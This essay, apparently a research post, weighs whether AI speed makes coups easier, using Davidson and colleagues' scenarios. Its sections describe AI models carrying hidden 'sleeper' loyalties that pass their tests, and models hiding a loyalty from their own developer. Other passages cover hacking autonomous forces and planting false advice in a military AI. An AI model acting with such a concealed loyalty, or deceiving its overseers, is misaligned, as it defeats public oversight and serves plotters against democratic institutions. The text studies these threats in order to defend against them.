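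An AI system with a hidden loyalty passes its tests and appears to serve the public while working for someone outside the chain of command. If an AI company had automated its research, its head could have the next generation of models built with this loyalty. Those models would build it into their successors, until a version reached the armed forces. Researchers have already made simple "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a chosen condition, such as a certain date, triggers them.

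Exclusive access means a few people control AI far stronger than anyone else's. They could use it to plan, to hack or to design weapons.

### Planning speed

Fast thinking helps plotters most when they have exclusive access to the AI, since opponents with equally good AI could plan just as fast. Davidson and colleagues' figure of a month's or even a year's thinking in a day is for a single AI system. They also expect leading companies to be able to run millions or billions of copies by 2030, but that number is for copies that think at human speed. Faster thinking means fewer copies on the same hardware, so hardware that runs a million copies at human speed might run only 10,000 at a hundred times that speed. The fast copies suit a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last, while the slow ones suit a million separate tasks, such as looking for flaws in a million programs.

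A result from September 2026 gives some idea of what AI can do now. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They took 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 490 years for one person working 1,800 hours a year, though an agent's hour is not equivalent to a mathematician's. The agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released to the public, so a form of exclusive access already exists.

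In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought AI was too limited to help much with a coup. The planning half of premise 4 now looks much less speculative. But mathematics is unusually well suited to machine speed, because software can check a proof and agents can discard thousands of failed attempts without consequence. Plotters cannot keep retrying a coup until it works. In August 2025, on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*), Davidson gave a similar reason for expecting strategic planning to arrive later than mathematics and coding. Unlike plotters, the agents also didn't need anyone to obey them to finish the proof.

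### The scenarios at human speed

AI could let plotters plan faster, take many actions at once, act in secret, and replace people whose cooperation they would otherwise need. Only the first two raise tempo. Hidden systems can be in place for years before plotters use them, and a robot that obeys illegal orders is just as useful to plotters who move slowly. Davidson and colleagues' main scenarios combine these advantages in different ways.

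| Scenario | What AI mainly adds | Would it work at human speed? | Would speed be enough without replacing people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A head of state orders loyal military robots to take over | Replacement | Yes | No. Soldiers could refuse |
| Military robots with a hidden loyalty change sides | Secrecy and replacement | Yes | No |
| Officials hack autonomous forces and impose martial law | Many actions at once | Probably not | No. Human troops would still have to agree |
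| A company builds a drone army in secret | Replacement, secrecy and fast research | Unlikely | Unlikely. Workers could talk |
| Officers plant false advice in a military AI system | Many actions at once | Yes, if the advice reaches everyone together | Possibly, if officers believe it |
| An incumbent removes checks with AI advice | Better planning | Yes. Leaders have done it without AI | Speed is hardly needed |

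Davidson told Filan that a president with loyal robots could seize power without a brilliant AI strategist, because the strategy would be obvious. The president would probably use as little force as possible, ignoring one check after another and sending drones to clear the streets when people protested. This could take years. Davidson found it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access would be enough by itself, and thought its most obvious use would be to get advice on how to install loyal systems. He put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up". He doubted whether an executive would go as far as planting a hidden loyalty and whether the plan would work technically, and neither doubt depends much on speed.

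Hugo Chávez's career shows that a slow seizure of power can succeed where a fast one fails. His 1992 coup attempt collapsed within a day, and he went to prison. He won the presidency in 1998, and he and Nicolás Maduro then removed Venezuela's checks on presidential power over about two decades, without AI. Davidson calls the country the best case study of an executive coup. The comparison is imperfect because Chávez had far more authority as president than as a rebel officer, but it is enough to show that speed isn't necessary. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the scenarios with Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, also stressed gradual routes to concentrated power when she spoke to Qureshi in December 2025.

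Tempo matters most in the hacking scenario. If plotters took over military systems one at a time, the army could disconnect the rest, so they would have to hack many at once, much as Warden wanted aircraft to strike many targets at once. That becomes easier if one company's AI designs most of the systems and reuses the same software, because a single flaw could then give access to many of them. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers how close this is, focusing on Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first withheld from the public because it was so good at hacking. The post quotes security analysts who expect such a model to turn unknown flaws into working attacks in less than an hour. A few people could then cause disruption that once required a large team. But they would gain an army only if the hacked machines could fight without soldiers,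 since hacking a human regiment's radios can cut off its communications but can't make its soldiers join a coup.

The drone army depends on speed in a different way, because shorter projects give people less time to expose them. Suppose a secret project needs 1,000 workers for a year, and each has a 0.5% chance of revealing it during that year. The chance that nobody does is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%. If AI helped the same staff finish ten times faster, the chance would rise to about 61%. Using AI to replace all but 100 of the workers would have the same effect on the original schedule, and replacing all but ten would raise the chance to 95%. Replacement can therefore reduce the risk further than speed can, since manufacturing and test flights take a minimum amount of time. A company that grew fast enough might also outrun antitrust cases, which often last for years, and this is probably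 the closest any of the scenarios comes to outrunning a court.

The false-advice scenario leaves human soldiers in place and changes what they believe. Most of the armed forces use the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell everyone at once that the coup has wide support and is already complete. This could work on Singh's account of coups, because each officer knows that the others consult the same adviser. The AI's speed of thought adds little, since one prepared message would be enough. The plan depends on trust in a single source, so it could fail, as the broadcast in Turkey did, if the president appeared on television or another company's adviser gave a different answer.

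*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment. A convincing account also has to explain why the mechanisms of correction fail. In the hacking scenario, they fail largely because they respond too late. In most of the others, it is because the people who would have refused no longer hold the jobs, or because nobody notices in time that the machines serve someone else.

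### Ten per cent loyal, ninety per cent idle

Filan suggested that a plotter would have trouble if military AI systems were as varied in their loyalties as people are. Davidson replied that 10% of the systems might be enough for the plotter if the other 90% "defer to inaction" in a constitutional crisis.

Suppose an army has 1,000 equally strong autonomous units and 100 of them obey the plotters. If the other 900 do nothing, the plotters face no opposition and can take as long as they like to reach the capital. If more than 100 of them, or one in nine, defend the government, the plotters are outnumbered. The outcome depends on what the 900 do without new instructions, which their designers decided long before the coup.

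Speed matters only under some of the possible defaults. If the 900 units stay idle until the government sends a valid order, which takes six hours, the plotters have that long to capture the people or equipment needed to send it, and acting faster improves their chances. If the units have standing instructions to protect the legislature, they can respond within seconds, and quicker planning gains the plotters very little. If nobody has the authority to activate the units, the plotters don't need to be fast.

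Human armies have often stood aside too. Davidson and colleagues mention that 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten carried out the coup in Ghana in 1981. But soldiers who stand aside are guessing who will win and may change sides within hours, as some officers did in Berlin in July 1944. A radio announcement cannot bluff a machine with a fixed default, and a loyal general cannot persuade it to change sides.

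Designers could have good reason to make a robot stop when it cannot tell who its lawful commander is, since stopping seems safer than picking a side. But stopping helps whoever already has forces in motion, and plotters may be able to cause it deliberately. Davidson and colleagues note that a head of state who could not gain control of military systems by hacking might still manage to keep them out of the fight. Plotters who got hold of the off-switch they recommend for autonomous weapons could also use it to shut down the weapons defending the government.

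### What machines cannot hurry

As with the division's counterattack, faster planning would shorten only part of a seizure of power. Suppose a seizure needs 30 days of planning, 10 of moving forces and 20 of getting officials to comply. AI that planned a hundred times faster would cut the total from 60 days to about 30, and even instant planning could not cut it below 30.

Lack of legal authority is another limit. Davidson points out that an outsider's AI could analyse a situation and recommend a response but would have no formal power to act within the political system. The same applies to a plotter's AI. It can draft a decree in a second, but a bank or a state governor still needs a reason to treat the decree as valid.

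People's beliefs also change slowly, although AI may be able to speed this up. Davidson recalled two studies, one of them on a Reddit debating forum, in which AI was nearly as persuasive as the most persuasive people. But winning an online argument is much easier than convincing an official that a new ruler will still be in power next month, because that belief depends on what the official sees other people do.

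Automation could loosen all these limits. Robots already stationed in the capital would not have to travel there. Automated ministries would carry out a decree without checking whether it was lawful, and a ruler who needed no clerks would not have to wait for them to accept the new order. An automated central bank might refuse to pay someone like Kapp, as human officials did in 1920, but it would pay at once if his supporters controlled its software. Strikes and other non-cooperation would then lose much of their force, as Davidson and colleagues warn.

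This is a strong reply, but it makes speed a result of having replaced people. Replacing them takes contracts, budgets, factories and testing, much of it in public and over years, so opponents have a chance to respond long before anyone gives an illegal order. They may understand the danger in time and still lack the power to stop it. In one of Davidson's examples, people object that the president could use the robots to stage a coup, but the president pushes the plan through with the help of supporters and a foreign threat.

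A company with a secret plan would face other delays. Davidson expects armed forces to use hundreds of specialised AI systems, and a company's main model would have to pass its hidden loyalty into all the relevant ones while contractors and military security staff checked the designs. Evidence could also surface later, because if someone had kept a copy of an old model, a test invented five years afterwards could reveal what the company had done to it, whatever the company did in the meantime. Filan added that a company able to hide a loyalty from everyone else should worry that its AI is hiding one from the company. Davidson thought good internal tests might settle that worry, but they would take time too.

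The best remaining case for premise 4 is that AI might speed up the preparation for a coup. If AI automates research and then manufacturing, Davidson and colleagues expect many dangerous abilities to appear at around the same time. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law on military robots could cope with a ten-year rollout but not with a six-month one. A plotter could then take advantage of robots arriving before the rules for them, without having to do anything fast on the day of the coup.

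### Defences

For this reason, Davidson argued on the Future of Life Institute podcast for having protections in place "by the time things are going really fast". He proposed AI systems that follow the law and report suspicious activity to several powerful people. Such systems respond without waiting for someone to make a new decision, much as Iran's provincial commanders did.

Standing rules can also make delay work against the plotters. For example, a legislature could authorize autonomous forces to operate inside the country for only 30 days at a time, with the authority lapsing unless it voted for renewal, as Italy's emergency decrees lapse unless parliament approves them. Anyone who closed the legislature would then lose the use of those forces within a month. This would work only if the rule were built into the machines' software and the ruler could not change it alone.

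Getting a machine to refuse unlawful orders is hard because the law is often unclear. Davidson thinks an army of robots loyal to the president would violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he is not confident that its text forbids one. He suggested that AI could follow its best prediction of how the Supreme Court would rule if it ruled in good faith. Without that condition, the judges could use the machines to stage a coup. Filan, by contrast, worried that perfect enforcement of the law could make a state too rigid; the United States itself began with an illegal break from Britain.

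Davidson and colleagues also propose requiring several senior officials to approve orders to military AI, possibly with a judicial veto. Each approval slows the response, so a government that expects hyperwar will be tempted to drop the requirement. Fear of a faster foreign enemy could therefore weaken a country's protection against its own leader, even if no war comes.

Using several suppliers sacrifices less speed. One company's AI could operate a robot while another's had the power to shut it down, and each could test the other for hidden loyalties. If each had a 5% chance of serving the same plotter, and the risks were independent, the chance that both did would be 0.25%. That chance would rise towards 5% if both companies used the same AI model to design their systems. The shutdown power also has the same drawback as the off-switch, because one disloyal supplier could use it to disable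 the defenders.

Courts and legislatures can use AI too, and Hadshar told Qureshi that several branches of government should have access to the best systems. The court in the earlier example received 30 urgent cases a month and could hear only 20. If AI helped its judges prepare, they might be able to hear all 30, which would stop the backlog from growing but would not make a president obey the rulings.

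Anthropic has already given selected companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, early access to Mythos, one of the strongest models, so they could fix their software before others had similar hacking tools. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* calls this a useful precedent because it narrows the gap between attackers and defenders. The arrangement also left a private company to decide which institutions deserved protection.

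Governments could misuse concern about coups. A LessWrong commenter replying to Davidson and colleagues imagined leaders who "mitigate" the risk by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies. Davidson and colleagues accept that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose. They still expect safeguards to help, because many people who might seize power are opportunists who would try only if it looked easy.
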